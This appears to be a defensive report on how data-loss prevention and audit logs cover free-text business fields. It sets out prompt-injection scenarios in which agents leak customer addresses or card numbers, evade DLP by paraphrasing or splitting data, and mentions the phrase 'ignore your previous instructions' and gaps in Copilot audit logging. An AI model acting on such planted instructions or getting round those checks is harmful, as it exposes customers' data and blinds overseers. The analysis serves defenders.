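Data-loss prevention (DLP) software is meant to catch mistakes like a coding assistant copying live passwords into a work record. But it skips many free-text fields, often misses confidential information written in ordinary sentences, and generally does not check for planted instructions.

### How a rule decides

Many DLP rules start with a pattern. Purview, Microsoft's data protection software, looks for card numbers of 14 to 19 digits, according to Microsoft's *Credit card number*. Order numbers can be that long too, so the software also runs a checksum, a calculation that valid card numbers satisfy. Starting with the second-to-last digit and moving left, it doubles every other digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a well-known test number,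 the total is 30, so the number passes. Changing any one digit would make it fail, but a random number still has a one in ten chance of passing. (Purview ignores numbers reserved for testing, so a company that tries out its rule with this one may wrongly conclude that the rule is broken.)

The software then checks the surrounding text. Purview assigns low confidence to a card number that stands alone, and high confidence if an expiry date or a keyword such as "Visa" or "security code" appears within 300 characters. Its keywords also include "transaction" and "reference number", which are common in support tickets. If a long order number near one of these happens to fit a card brand's pattern and pass the checksum, Purview can classify it as a card number with high confidence.

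Google's detectors also combine patterns with context. But in Google Sheets, they count nearby words only if they are in the same cell, so the column heading "Card number" doesn't help them identify the numbers below it. Google says in its *DLP for Drive FAQ* that it cannot guarantee that DLP will catch all sensitive data.

An administrator also sets thresholds. The sample rule in Google's *About DLP for Calendar* blocks an event that contains one card number, if the software rates the match as highly likely. Other rules require many matches, and one of Microsoft's examples is an email with 95 Social Security numbers sent to someone outside the company. A high threshold reduces false alarms, but an agent that writes one number in each of 95 tickets would not reach it.

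Some rules act on a sensitivity label, such as "Highly Confidential", that a person or program has attached to a file, regardless of the file's wording. But if an agent describes a labelled contract in a ticket comment, the comment doesn't inherit the label. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* shows that rules for messages in Teams, its chat program, cannot use sensitivity labels at all.

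Newer detectors use machine learning. Google's *New intelligent, content based detection and additional regional security detectors* (2022) introduced models that recognise contracts, résumés, source code and other kinds of document. These models detect text that resembles a whole document rather than text that matches an exact pattern, so they would probably miss an agent's two-line note about a contract.

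### One customer, two notes

Suppose a shop's agent can read customer records and create events in Google Calendar, and the shop has turned on Google's sample rule. The agent tries to save an event with a note for a colleague to call Dana Whitfield about her order, and includes her full Visa number and expiry date. The number fits the pattern and passes the checksum, so Calendar blocks the save.

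The agent might instead write: "Call the florist on Mill Lane who is behind on her rent. She is leaving her husband, so don't send the bill to the house." Anyone who lives nearby could work out who she is. The note could harm her more than the card number would, since her bank can replace a card. But the rule finds no card number, so Calendar saves the event.

A stricter rule might catch some notes like this. Microsoft's *Sensitive information type entity definitions* lists detectors for full names, physical addresses and medical terms. But the note about the florist contains no full name or house number. Ordinary support notes often contain both, so a rule that blocked them would stop the shop from doing its work. Purview can also compare text with a company's own customer data, but this works only if the agent copies a value exactly. A large company can't practically list its customers'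 names in a Google rule, because a word list holds at most 950 words.

Here the agent paraphrased because people write notes that way. An attacker could ask for a paraphrase, or tell the agent to split a card number between two events. Microsoft's *Data loss prevention overview* describes DLP as protection against accidental sharing, and says that a determined user will find another way. A planted instruction can likewise make an agent evade DLP deliberately.

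### When and where the scan happens

Google Calendar scans an event when someone saves it, so a rule can block the text before anyone else reads it. Google Drive scans a file after it changes, but this can take a few hours, a day or longer, according to Google's *About DLP for Drive*. An outsider who already has access to the file may read the new text before the scan finishes.

Email rules usually apply when a message is sent. According to Google's *Create data protection rules*, the Gmail rules cover messages that the company's users send. Purview's email policies also depend on the sender, so they do not check what a customer writes to the support address.

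DLP can also run on an employee's computer, where it can block printing or copying to a USB stick. In the browser or on the network, it can inspect what staff send to services such as ChatGPT. *Microsoft 365 DLP*, a guide by the IT consultancy Consilien, notes that the software on the computer cannot scan data that isn't saved there as a file.

Both of these checks miss text from many business agents because the agents run on a software company's servers. When Zendesk's agent writes in a Zendesk ticket, the text doesn't pass through an employee's laptop or the customer company's network. Only a scanner inside Zendesk or connected to it can inspect the text.

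### What Google and Microsoft cover

The table shows which text Google's DLP and Purview can scan if an administrator has set up a rule and the company has the right licence. Its entries for other companies' programs are based on Consilien and on Netwrix's *Microsoft 365 DLP* (2026). Netwrix sells a competing product, but the two guides largely agree about Purview's limits.

| Text | Does DLP scan it? | Source |
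| --- | --- | --- |
| Body of a Google Doc, including suggested edits | Yes | Google |
| Comment in Google Docs, Sheets, Slides or Drawings | No | Google |
| Typed answer in Google Forms | No, although it scans the questions and uploaded files | Google |
| Title, description or location of a Google Calendar event | Yes | Google |
| Email that an employee sends through Exchange | Yes | Microsoft |
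| Message in a Teams channel | Yes, but not if the policy targets individual users instead of groups | Consilien |
| Data in Salesforce | In a preview version, and only after someone has stored it | Consilien |
| Slack message or Jira ticket | No | Netwrix |

In Google Docs, DLP scans text that an agent proposes as a suggested edit, but not the same text in a comment. A company that wants an agent to review documents could therefore let it suggest edits but not comment.

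Size limits matter less. Google's *View DLP content and rule size limits* says that DLP analyses the first 10 MB of text in a Drive file, though an earlier version of the page gave a limit of 1 MB. Ten megabytes is about ten million English characters, ten times the capacity of the longest NetSuite field. Purview extracts up to 2 MB of text from a file, which is also more than any of the business fields described earlier needs.

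Purview has separate rules for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. One checks the user's prompt for sensitive data, but Microsoft says it covers only typed text, not uploaded files. A request for a summary of a customer's complaint contains nothing sensitive itself, even if the complaint does. Another rule keeps Copilot from using the content of labelled files and emails, but it doesn't cover calendar invitations.

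Purview's preview for Salesforce covers *data at rest*, meaning data already in storage. This can help a company find old secrets, but an outsider may read an agent's reply before Purview scans it. Some of the limits Consilien describes concern files, such as PDFs that Purview cannot classify. Before relying on Purview, a company should test whether it scans the text of support cases.

Outside scanners are also limited to what a program's API lets them read. Broadcom's support note *CloudSOC not scanning SharePoint Lists* explains that the company's scanner could not read the contents of SharePoint lists because Microsoft's API did not expose them. Microsoft may have changed this since, but companies that rely on an outside scanner should check for the same problem.

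### Calendar events that belong to someone else

Until 2026, Google's data-loss prevention covered documents attached to a calendar event but not the text of the event. Google began beta testing rules for event titles, descriptions and locations on 11 February and made them generally available on 3 June (Google, 2026). The feature is off by default, and only some editions of Google's office software include it. An administrator can turn it on for the whole company or for particular groups, and choose whether a match blocks the event, warns the user or only creates a record.

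The data-loss prevention rules that apply to a calendar event depend on who owns it. According to Google (2026), the owner is the organiser if the event is on someone's main calendar, or the calendar's owner if it is on an additional one. When an outsider sends an invitation from their own calendar, they own the event, so the rules of the recipient's company don't apply to the invitation's description. If the outsider uses a personal Gmail account, no company's rules apply.

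The same problem affects data going out. Suppose the outsider lets guests edit the event, and a planted instruction makes an employee's agent copy a customer's card number from company data into the description. The outsider owns the event, so the company's rule would not block the change. This follows from Google's description of the feature, and a company can test it with two accounts. The company can avoid the problem by letting its agents edit only events its staff own. Google Drive also applies the file owner's policy, so an outsider's shared document raises the same concern.

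In Miggo's attack on Gemini, the assistant created an event in the user's own calendar, so the company's rules would have applied if the feature had existed and been on. A rule against card numbers would still have allowed a summary of meetings. Google's other sample rule, which looks for a project's code name and its abbreviation, might have caught the summary if it had named a secret project, but not if Gemini had described the project in other words.

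### The secrets in Salesforce support cases

In August 2025, hackers stole data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. They had obtained access tokens for Drift, an AI chatbot from Salesloft that the companies had connected to Salesforce. The tokens let them read customer records with the chatbot's permissions, so they did not need to trick its language model. Krebs on Security (2025) reports Google's finding that the theft lasted from 8 August to at least 18 August and did not involve a vulnerability in Salesforce.

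One victim was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had the text fields of its support cases stolen. The hackers exported the text with a single bulk request in just over three minutes, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. They then tried to delete the export job to hide the theft.

Customers who ask for technical help often paste in logs and settings, and some of these contain passwords. SecurityWeek reports that Google thought the hackers mainly wanted such credentials. They searched for passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud service, among other things, according to Larsen's *UNC6395*. The Record reports that Cloudflare told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised, including logs, tokens and passwords.

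Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. A company that regularly scanned its stored tickets this way could remove many such secrets before anyone stole them, although scanning data at rest happens too late to stop an agent's reply.

### Data leaving and instructions arriving

DLP mostly looks for sensitive data leaving the company, but an attack through a free-text field starts with incoming text, which need not contain any sensitive data. Companies could add phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions" to a DLP rule to block text that contains them. This might catch crude attacks, but not text like Blue41's transfer description, which avoided such phrases. Support tickets that discuss these attacks would also trigger the rule.

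Microsoft has added one DLP control for incoming text, which stops Copilot from using emails from outside the company. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that the software compares the sender's domain with a list of the company's own domains. It doesn't have to judge whether the message contains an instruction, so the message's wording doesn't affect the result. The control also applies to messages that arrived before an administrator turned it on.

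Public testing of the control began in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), it is off by default and will not reach general release until June 2027. Microsoft says the control also covers agents that companies build in Copilot Studio and publish to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The block also stops Copilot from using legitimate emails from customers and suppliers. An executive might accept this, and Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the block only to likely targets of attack. A support agent could not do its job with this block, because almost everything it reads comes from outside the company. The block also depends only on the sender. If a help desk copies a customer's comment into a notification and sends it to staff from the company's own domain, the customer's words arrive in an internal email, and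 Copilot may read them.

### Blocking text as an agent writes it

Most monitoring detects leaks after they happen, but data-loss prevention (DLP) can prevent them. Google's DLP rules for Calendar also apply to changes made through the API, which many agents use. If an agent tries to save an event that contains a card number, a blocking rule rejects the change and Google emails the user an explanation. The rule works the same way whether the agent made a mistake or followed a planted instruction, and it doesn't rely on the model to recognise that the data is sensitive.

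This makes DLP most useful for data with a fixed form, such as card numbers and access keys. Google's *Enhance rules for advanced email content filtering with predefined detectors* says that Google can detect card numbers, but not every other type of data, with high confidence. Companies can first run a rule in a mode that only records matches, to see how much harmless text it would block.

For agents, blocking is safer than warning, because a warning works only if a person reads it and reconsiders. But a blocked agent may try again with different wording, and the second version may pass. If an agent's account triggers several blocks in a row, someone should check what it saved afterwards.

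## What logs record about a field and what they leave out

If data-loss prevention blocks an agent's text and the agent saves different text instead, someone can check the replacement only if a copy survives. Often the only copy is in the field itself, and the next edit overwrites it. Many business software logs are event logs, which leave out the text, so a company that wants to keep it needs a content log.

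### What an investigator needs

Suppose a stranger emails the kettle shop and hides an instruction for AI agents below a long quoted conversation that nobody is likely to open. A support worker, Marta, asks an agent to summarise the ticket. The agent follows the instruction, looks up another customer's home address and posts it in a public comment, where the stranger reads it. It then gives Marta an ordinary summary. Three weeks later the other customer complains that the shop gave out her address.

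To explain the leak, an investigator needs the text that the agent read, including the planted instruction, and the text that it wrote. He also needs to know which agent wrote the comment and which employee it was working for, since the shop may have to switch off the agent or question the employee. The hardest thing to show is that the agent had both the instruction and the address in its context when it wrote the comment. Without that evidence, the investigator can only guess that the suspicious email led to the leak.

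A log that covers only changes is not enough for this, because the attack begins when the agent reads something.

### How much text the logs keep

Salesforce can track changes to a field, such as a lead's company name, and keep the old and new values. It does less for long text fields, which have the most room for a planted instruction. Salesforce's guide to Field Audit Trail, a paid extension of this tracking, lists long text fields among those that customers cannot track. Salesforce Ben instead says that the history of some field types shows who made a change and when, but not the old and new values. Either way, the earlier text is not kept, so if the planted text in Noma's attack had also made the agent overwrite the lead's description afterwards, the field history would not have preserved the planted text.

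A company can track only 20 fields per type of record, or 60 with the paid extension. According to Salesforce Ben, the history also omits some changes by automated processes when the current user lacks the necessary permission. It could therefore miss changes that agents make through such processes.

GitHub's audit log leaves out text too. *Audit log events for your organization* lists entries for editing and deleting a commit comment (a remark on a saved code change). The entries include the account, access token, project and time, but have no field for the comment's text. The same category has no entry for posting a commit comment.

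A company can keep its own log of content, because GitHub can notify another program whenever something happens in a project. Documentation from Blocks, a platform for running agents, shows that the notification about a comment on an issue includes the comment's full text. But the company has to set this up before an attack and store the notifications itself.

The audit record for Microsoft 365 Copilot is more useful. According to Microsoft, it lists the user, the agent, the model, and each file, email or message that Copilot accessed. It also shows whether Copilot read, created or modified each item, and whether Microsoft's software detected a planted instruction in it. An investigator can start with the flagged items, but the software may have missed an attack in the others.

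The record contains ID numbers for the user's prompt and Copilot's response, but not their text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft omits the text for privacy and security, as it does the subject and body of emails in the audit log. Splunk gets the prompts through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal investigations. Microsoft says administrators can also view prompts and responses in another part of Purview. For agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says only that a separate tool "attempts to retrieve" the conversation.

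Even a complete conversation may not include everything the agent read. If Copilot summarised a file, the audit record contains a reference to the file, so the investigator has to open the file itself, which someone may have edited since.

Companies that build their own agents decide what to log. One common choice is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* marks the messages going into and out of a model as "Opt-In", so software that follows the standard omits them unless a developer chooses to record them. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, gives privacy as one reason for letting developers turn off recording, because users may enter sensitive or personal information.

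With the setting on, the log can hold most of what an investigator needs. In the standard's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool, and the tool's answer carries the same ID as the call. If Marta's agent kept such a log, the investigator could match the leaked address to the tool call that fetched it. But the standard, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still had "Development" status in April 2026, so two products that support it may record different things.

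Logs also expire. *Control 3.1*, a guide to Microsoft's audit settings, says that Copilot interaction records last 180 days by default, even for customers whose email and SharePoint records last a year. Microsoft keeps records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days too, but only if the customer has turned on a feature billed per record. GitHub's audit log covers 180 days, according to agenticlately's *GH-600 Study Prep*, which quotes GitHub's documentation. Salesforce field history lasts longer, and is available for 18 months on screen and up to 24 through the API, according to Salesforce Ben.

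A 180-day period would have been enough for the false police tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days. It may be too short for an instruction that an agent has copied into its saved notes, since the agent can act on it at any later time.

### Copilot reads that left no entry

A log can also omit events that it is documented to record. On 4 July 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without creating an audit entry for it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that the researcher then found users could cause this deliberately by how they asked for the summary. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to go through confidential files without leaving the usual audit entries.

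The researcher reported the flaw the same day. On 2 August Microsoft said it would release a full fix on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a CVE number, the identifier companies use to look up known software flaws, because the fix would reach customers automatically. It also told Pistachio it did not plan to inform customers. This seems wrong, since the fix did not restore the missing entries, and a company that didn't know about the flaw would keep treating its old logs as complete.

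Copilot audit logs from before 18 August 2025 may be incomplete. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. If so, entries may be missing from a long period. Pistachio goes further and says the audit log of any organisation with Copilot licences is "probably wrong", because the problem also occurred by accident, but it does not report how often this happened.

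OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the flaw as an incident, although it describes no specific harm. The lack of reported harm is weak evidence that nobody misused the flaw, because a victim would have looked for misuse in the log that was missing the entries.

Pistachio explains that when Copilot opens a file for a user, the log lists the file under a Copilot interaction instead of the usual file-access event. Investigators who search only for file-access events will therefore miss it, even when the log is complete.

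Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a different gap in Copilot Studio. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that in August and September 2025 the audit log omitted four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation said it recorded. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation log and published the altered agent without creating an audit entry. They could then have questioned the agent anonymously without leaving a Copilot interaction record, because Microsoft creates one only when the user has logged in.

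Microsoft fixed the logging by October, but in November Datadog found that two of the four events were again missing or appeared only sometimes. These were the removal of the login requirement and the change to conversation logging, probably the two a defender would most want to see. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

The rule about logged-in users matters even when there is no attack. An agent on a company's public website may serve mostly anonymous visitors, so the company needs a separate log of the agent's conversations. Companies can check whether an action is logged the way Datadog did, by taking the action in a test account, waiting a day and looking for the entry.

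### Whose name is in the log

In the kettle shop, the agent connects to the help desk through Marta's account, so the ticket names her as the author of a comment she never wrote. An attack like Cato's on Jira could create the same false record. A manager unaware of the agent would reasonably conclude that the employee whose account it used had leaked the data. An employee who did leak data could also blame the agent, and the log would not show which of them had done it.

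Some companies instead give an agent a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The log then shows that software wrote the comment. But if 50 support workers use the agent through one service account, the log doesn't show whose question led to the comment. If several agents share the account, the log doesn't show which agent wrote it either.

Copilot's audit record avoids both problems by naming the user and the agent separately. GitHub's log entries have fields that show whether the actor was an agent or a bot, and agenticlately shows how an administrator can search for everything GitHub's Copilot did in an organisation. This is less helpful if a coding agent uses a developer's access token, because GitHub may then attribute the agent's actions to the developer. The entries identify the token, so the developer can solve this by creating a separate one for the agent.

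### Reconstructing the leaked address

The table shows what different logs would reveal about Marta's ticket. The agent read the stranger's email and then the other customer's record before posting the comment.

| Log | What it would show | What it would not show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket history that keeps comment text, like Zendesk's | The stranger's email, the comment with the address, the times, and Marta as the comment's author | That an agent wrote the comment, or that it had read the other customer's record |
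| Event log without text, like GitHub's | If it covers new comments, that Marta's account posted one, when, and with which token | The planted instruction, the address and what the agent read |
| Interaction record like Copilot's | Marta, the agent, the model, references to both records, and a warning if a detector noticed the instruction | The text of Marta's request, the email, the customer's record and the comment |
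| OpenTelemetry log with message content off | The timing and order of the agent's steps | The text, and possibly which tickets the agent opened |
| OpenTelemetry log with message content on | Marta's request, the planted instruction, the address and the comment, in order | Which parts of the email Marta saw on her screen |
| Data-loss prevention log | A match, if a rule covered addresses in ticket comments | Anything, if no rule did |

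If the investigator has only the ticket history, Marta is the obvious suspect. An interaction record like Copilot's would largely clear her, because it would show that an agent opened the other customer's record while working on the stranger's ticket. The investigator could then read the stranger's email in full and find the instruction.

This works only if the email is still there. In the Cline case, Bargury could recover the attacker's original text only because a public archive had copied it. No such archive exists for a shop's private tickets.

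At most, a log shows that the agent had the instruction in its context and then took the action it described. That is strong evidence that the instruction caused the leak, but not proof. The investigator can test this by giving the agent the same ticket several times in a copy of the system, both with and without the planted text. If the agent posts the address only when the text is present, little doubt remains. The test requires the same version of the model, so the model name and version in Copilot's record are worth keeping.

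### The case against keeping the text

A content log creates another copy of sensitive data. In the kettle shop, it would hold the leaked address and whatever else the agent read that day. If an agent had read the support cases that hackers stole from Cloudflare, a content log would have contained the same customer passwords, possibly with weaker protection than the cases themselves.

Data-protection law also limits how much a company may keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be relevant and limited to what the company needs for its purpose, a principle called *minimisation*. The CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, has applied this principle to comment fields. Fasken's *Comments Regarding Customers or Users* (2019) describes a 2015 decision on a household appliance company whose customer-service staff had recorded 5,858 irrelevant comments, including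 insults and notes about customers' illnesses. The CNIL ordered the company to detect such comments automatically and make its staff aware of the rules.

In February 2019 the CNIL published guidance on comment fields. Fasken, a Canadian law firm, cites it in a list of good practices that includes training, regular automated checks of the fields and, wherever possible, drop-down menus, which would also keep out planted instructions.

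The CNIL was stricter later that year in *Délibération de la formation restreinte n°SAN-2019-010 du 21 novembre 2019* (2019), which concerns Futura Internationale, a company that installed insulation and heat pumps. Call-centre workers had typed insults and remarks about people's health into the company's customer software. The company eventually deleted the excessive comments and displayed a notice to users of the software. The CNIL decided that a notice was not enough and that the company had to either block certain terms as people entered them or run an automated review of the comments every day.

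These decisions are a reason to store no more text than necessary, but they also support monitoring. A daily review can check comments in the database without copying them. A content log keeps a copy, so an improper comment stays in the log after an employee deletes it from a customer's record. As Fasken points out, customers may also ask to see what a company has written about them. The company might then have to search its logs as well as its customer records.

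Minimisation allows content logs, since investigating attacks can be a legitimate purpose, but it makes a permanent copy of everything hard to justify. The shop could keep the full text only when an agent has read something from an outsider and then written to a record. It could let only investigators open these logs and delete them sooner than the event log. If it deleted the text after 30 days, the investigator in Marta's case would have had nine days left to retrieve it when the customer complained. If a case took as long to notice as the one in the police tip, the text would already be gone.

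A log can instead store a *hash* of the text, a short code that software calculates from it. Changing even one letter changes the code, so the investigator can check whether the email in the ticket is exactly what the agent read, but he can't use the code to recover a deleted email. Hashing is also poor protection for short entries such as phone numbers, because a thief can calculate the code for every possible number and look for a match.

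### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have automatic event logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act has no general requirement that logs contain the text the system read or wrote. It sets detailed minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and those logs must include the input data that led to a match.

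Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data-protection law, provide otherwise. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so a company that relied on a log with a 180-day limit would fall one to four days short.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

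An agent that answers questions about kettles would normally not be high-risk, so the Act's logging duties would not cover Marta's case even after 2027. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally count as high-risk. Applicants write much of the text it reads, and one of them could plant an instruction to rank their application first. A log that recorded only the time and the applicant's ID would not show the employer why that person was ranked first.

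## How Australian banks came to monitor payment descriptions

Banks keep the text of payment descriptions because it appears on customers' statements. Yet Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, learned only around the start of 2020 that some people were using that text to threaten others. The bank has since built two systems to monitor the field and has published how one of them works. This is the best-documented case of a company starting to monitor a free-text field it had ignored.

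### Threats for one cent

Australia's New Payments Platform opened in 2018 and allowed payment descriptions of up to 280 characters. It also introduced PayID, which lets people receive money through a phone number or email address. Anyone who knew a person's registered number could then send them a message with a one-cent transfer, even if that person had blocked their calls.

Commonwealth Bank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) describes a man whose former partner had blocked his number and social media accounts and moved house. He sent her a few hundred payments, totalling 2.38 Australian dollars, with threats in the descriptions.

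Commonwealth Bank discovered the problem when it noticed disturbing messages in the account of a customer who was experiencing domestic violence. It then analysed three months of transfers and reported that more than 8,000 customers had received multiple small deposits, often of less than a dollar, with potentially abusive descriptions (Commonwealth Bank, 2020). One customer had received almost 900 messages, according to iTnews' *CBA, other banks weigh IT countermeasures against digital payment abuse*. *One million abusive transactions blocked* (Yallop, 2025), an article on the bank's website, gives 8,000 as the number of messages rather than customers. The count of customers is more credible, because the bank's other reports repeat it and each of these customers had received several messages.

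Not all 8,000 were victims of domestic violence. The descriptions ranged from jokes with swear words to serious threats, and almost two thirds of the transactions went to people under 25.

### A list of forbidden words

In June 2020 Commonwealth Bank announced that it could refuse abusive transactions and close the senders' accounts. Later that year it added a filter that rejects a transfer if the description contains a threatening or offensive word. The bank says the filter blocked over 100,000 transactions from May to July 2021.

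The sender of a blocked payment could change the wording and try again. iTnews' *CBA turns to machine learning to combat abusive messaging* reports that David Cohen, the bank's deputy chief executive, told a parliamentary committee the filter was "quite easy" to get around by misspelling words or replacing letters with symbols. *Detection of Abuse in Financial Transaction Descriptions Using Machine Learning* (Leontjeva, Richards and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "unblock", which often appeared in abusive payments and which senders began to write as "un-block" or "u.n.b.l.o.c.k".

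A bank can add new spellings to its list, but this won't catch a message like "I'm standing outside your house". Each word is harmless on its own, and a filter that blocked those words would stop many ordinary payments.

AUSTRAC's 2021 guide on payment text fields covers these weaknesses and the false positives that lists of terms produce. The guide therefore combines the text with other signals, including the value and frequency of the payments, whether money flows only one way, and the relationship between the two people. A sender can easily change the wording but still has to make a separate transfer for each message.

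### How Commonwealth Bank's model works

In 2021 the bank added a machine-learning model to find serious abuse that the filter missed. Leontjeva and her colleagues, who work at the bank, explain that the model judges the messages from one sender to one recipient together, rather than one at a time. "I love you" is a normal thing to write to a partner, but it looks like harassment if the sender repeats it every five minutes after the recipient has asked them to stop. Grouping all of a customer's messages would not work well either, because an abuser may harass one person and pay many others normally.

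The model scores each pair of sender and recipient using one month of transfers. If a man threatens both his former wife and his child, the model scores two pairs, one for each recipient.

Some of the model's inputs describe the payments, such as their amounts and the largest number made in one day. Others measure the text, including its length and the proportion of spaces, which can reveal that someone ran words together to evade the filter. Three existing language tools also score each description for emotion, positive or negative sentiment, and toxicity, which includes threats and insults. The software adds up the toxicity scores over the month, so many mildly hostile messages can count as much as a single vicious one. It calculates the same inputs for payments from the recipient back to the sender, because people often avoid replying to an abuser.

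A *random forest*, which combines the results of many decision trees, then estimates how likely the pair is to be highly abusive. The bank trained it on 1,039 pairs, of which domestic violence experts had labelled 283 as highly abusive, with 87% agreement. The harmless examples included customers who sent each other song lyrics, so the model would not learn to flag every long or chatty description.

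When the researchers repeatedly trained the model on part of this data and tested it on the rest, about 68% of the pairs it flagged were abusive, and it found about 74% of the abusive pairs. Abuse is harder to find in real data, because fewer than five cases in a million are abusive in a given month. For February 2022, reviewers checked the 50 highest-scoring pairs and found that 35 were highly abusive, including all of the top 25. Nobody checked the lower-scoring pairs, so this test doesn't show how much abuse the model missed.

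The bank's specialists review the highest-scoring cases by hand. They can contact the recipient, disconnect the recipient's account from PayID, open a new account for them, or warn the sender by letter. According to iTnews' *CBA to pilot transaction abuse referrals to NSW police*, the bank also arranged in 2023 to report cases in New South Wales to the police if the recipient agreed. The specialists have to judge whether and how to act in each case. Leontjeva and colleagues point out that both acting and failing to act can be dangerous, and the bank cannot tell from a score whether a warning letter would make a violent person angrier.

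The text was slightly more useful than the payment details. On F1, a measure that combines the two percentages above and has a maximum of 1, the three language tools alone scored 0.67 and the payment details alone scored 0.61. All the inputs together scored 0.69, and adding information about replies raised this to 0.70. But even the text-only versions used a month of messages for each pair, not a single description.

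### Many blocked payments, few investigations

Other large banks have filters too. NAB (2025) says its filter blocks more than 1,300 offensive words and phrases, and Banking Day reported Westpac's figures in 2021. The figures in the table cover different periods, so they can't be used to tell which bank has the most abuse.

| Bank and period | Payments blocked | Follow-up | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
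| Commonwealth Bank, May to July 2021 | Over 100,000 | 229 senders reviewed by hand; about 40 letters | Commonwealth Bank, iTnews |
| Westpac, reported in 2021 | 24,000 | Over 800 warning letters, suspensions or cancellations | Banking Day |
| NAB, 2022 to December 2025 | Over 580,000 | About 530 warning letters | NAB |
| Commonwealth Bank, to December 2025 | Over one million | Over 1,500 cases reviewed a year | Yallop |

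NAB sent about one letter for every 1,100 messages it blocked, which doesn't necessarily mean that it neglects serious cases. Westpac's 24,000 blocked payments came from 19,000 customers, or little more than one each, so most of those senders were probably not harassing anyone persistently. Blocking the message is enough when, for example, a customer swears at a friend in a payment for pizza.

Cohen said the customers who got Commonwealth Bank's 40 letters stopped sending abusive messages. But the bank cannot see messages sent outside its own systems, and some of these customers may have switched to another bank or another way of reaching their victims.

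The bank's totals are less informative than they look. In November 2023, it reported having blocked nearly one million transactions (Commonwealth Bank, 2023). At the 2021 rate, the filter would have blocked about 800,000 more by December 2025, but the bank still gave the total as "over one million". It seems more likely that the bank kept repeating an old round figure than that the number of blocked payments fell sharply, since its customer advocate, Angela MacMillan, said in February 2026 that the abuse was not becoming less frequent.

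The figure of 1,500 cases a year also dates from 2023, and may be an average over several years. Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) says the model now identifies over 3,600 cases a year for the bank's specialists to review. An increase in reviewed cases would not prove that abuse had increased, because the number also depends on how many cases the team has time to review.

There is some evidence that monitoring helps victims. AUSTRAC says its guide led banks to submit more reports about abusive messages, and that the project contributed to the arrests of several high-risk offenders. The reports also helped police confirm that some offenders had broken court orders by contacting their victims through payments. AUSTRAC adds that the data has saved lives, but gives no figures. The banks' numbers do not measure how many abusive messages still reach people.

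Banks rarely close an account over abusive payment descriptions. Parliament of Australia's *Safety by design and industry wide options for reform* cites a sample in which six banks, including the four largest, had together ended about 37 banking services because of financial abuse or abusive descriptions.

Smaller banks may do much less monitoring. The industry's guideline on domestic violence has covered abusive descriptions since April 2021 (Australian Banking Association, *Preventing and responding to family and domestic violence*, 2021). But in December 2024 a parliamentary inquiry still saw a need for minimum standards for every bank, and it recommended that the government consider penalties for the senders (Parliament of Australia, *Financial abuse*, 2024). *Customer-owned banks move to stop products being used for abuse* (Martin, October 2026) reports that the government supported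 58 of the inquiry's 61 recommendations, but does not list them. By then, 23 customer-owned banks had changed their terms to say that misuse has consequences. These terms let a bank act against an abuser, but the bank still has to find the messages.

### What carries over to AI agents

A single message is often as ambiguous in a support ticket as in a bank transfer. If the kettle shop's agent writes a home address in a public comment, it may be the customer's own address, which is normal, or someone else's, which is a leak. To tell which, the shop needs to know who can read the ticket and whose record the agent opened before commenting. Commonwealth Bank had the equivalent information in its payment records, but many business programs do not log what an agent reads.

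Separating blocking from investigating, as the bank does, would also work well for monitoring agents. A filter has to accept or reject a message within moments, and each rejection shows the sender which wording to avoid. The model runs in the background, so senders don't learn from it, and it can analyse a month of messages before flagging anyone. A company could likewise block card numbers as an agent writes them and review the rest of the agent's text later, although that review would come too late to prevent a leak.

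The signs that banks use to detect harassment would often be absent from an attack on an agent. Harassment usually involves many messages, whereas Miggo's attack on Gemini needed only one calendar event. The banks' systems would probably miss even the instructions that researchers planted in payment descriptions for banking assistants, because these arrived in one or two transfers and did not need to contain threats or insults.

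A more basic difference is that the sender of an abusive message wants the victim to read it, and the victim can show it to the bank. Commonwealth Bank's review began with one such customer. Experts could label the training examples because the abuse was visible in the text, and the bank still retrains the model on cases its specialists have confirmed.

When an agent leaks data through a field, the person who reads the text may be the attacker, who has no reason to report it. The employee who asked the agent for help may see only a normal answer, and the customer whose data leaked may never find out.

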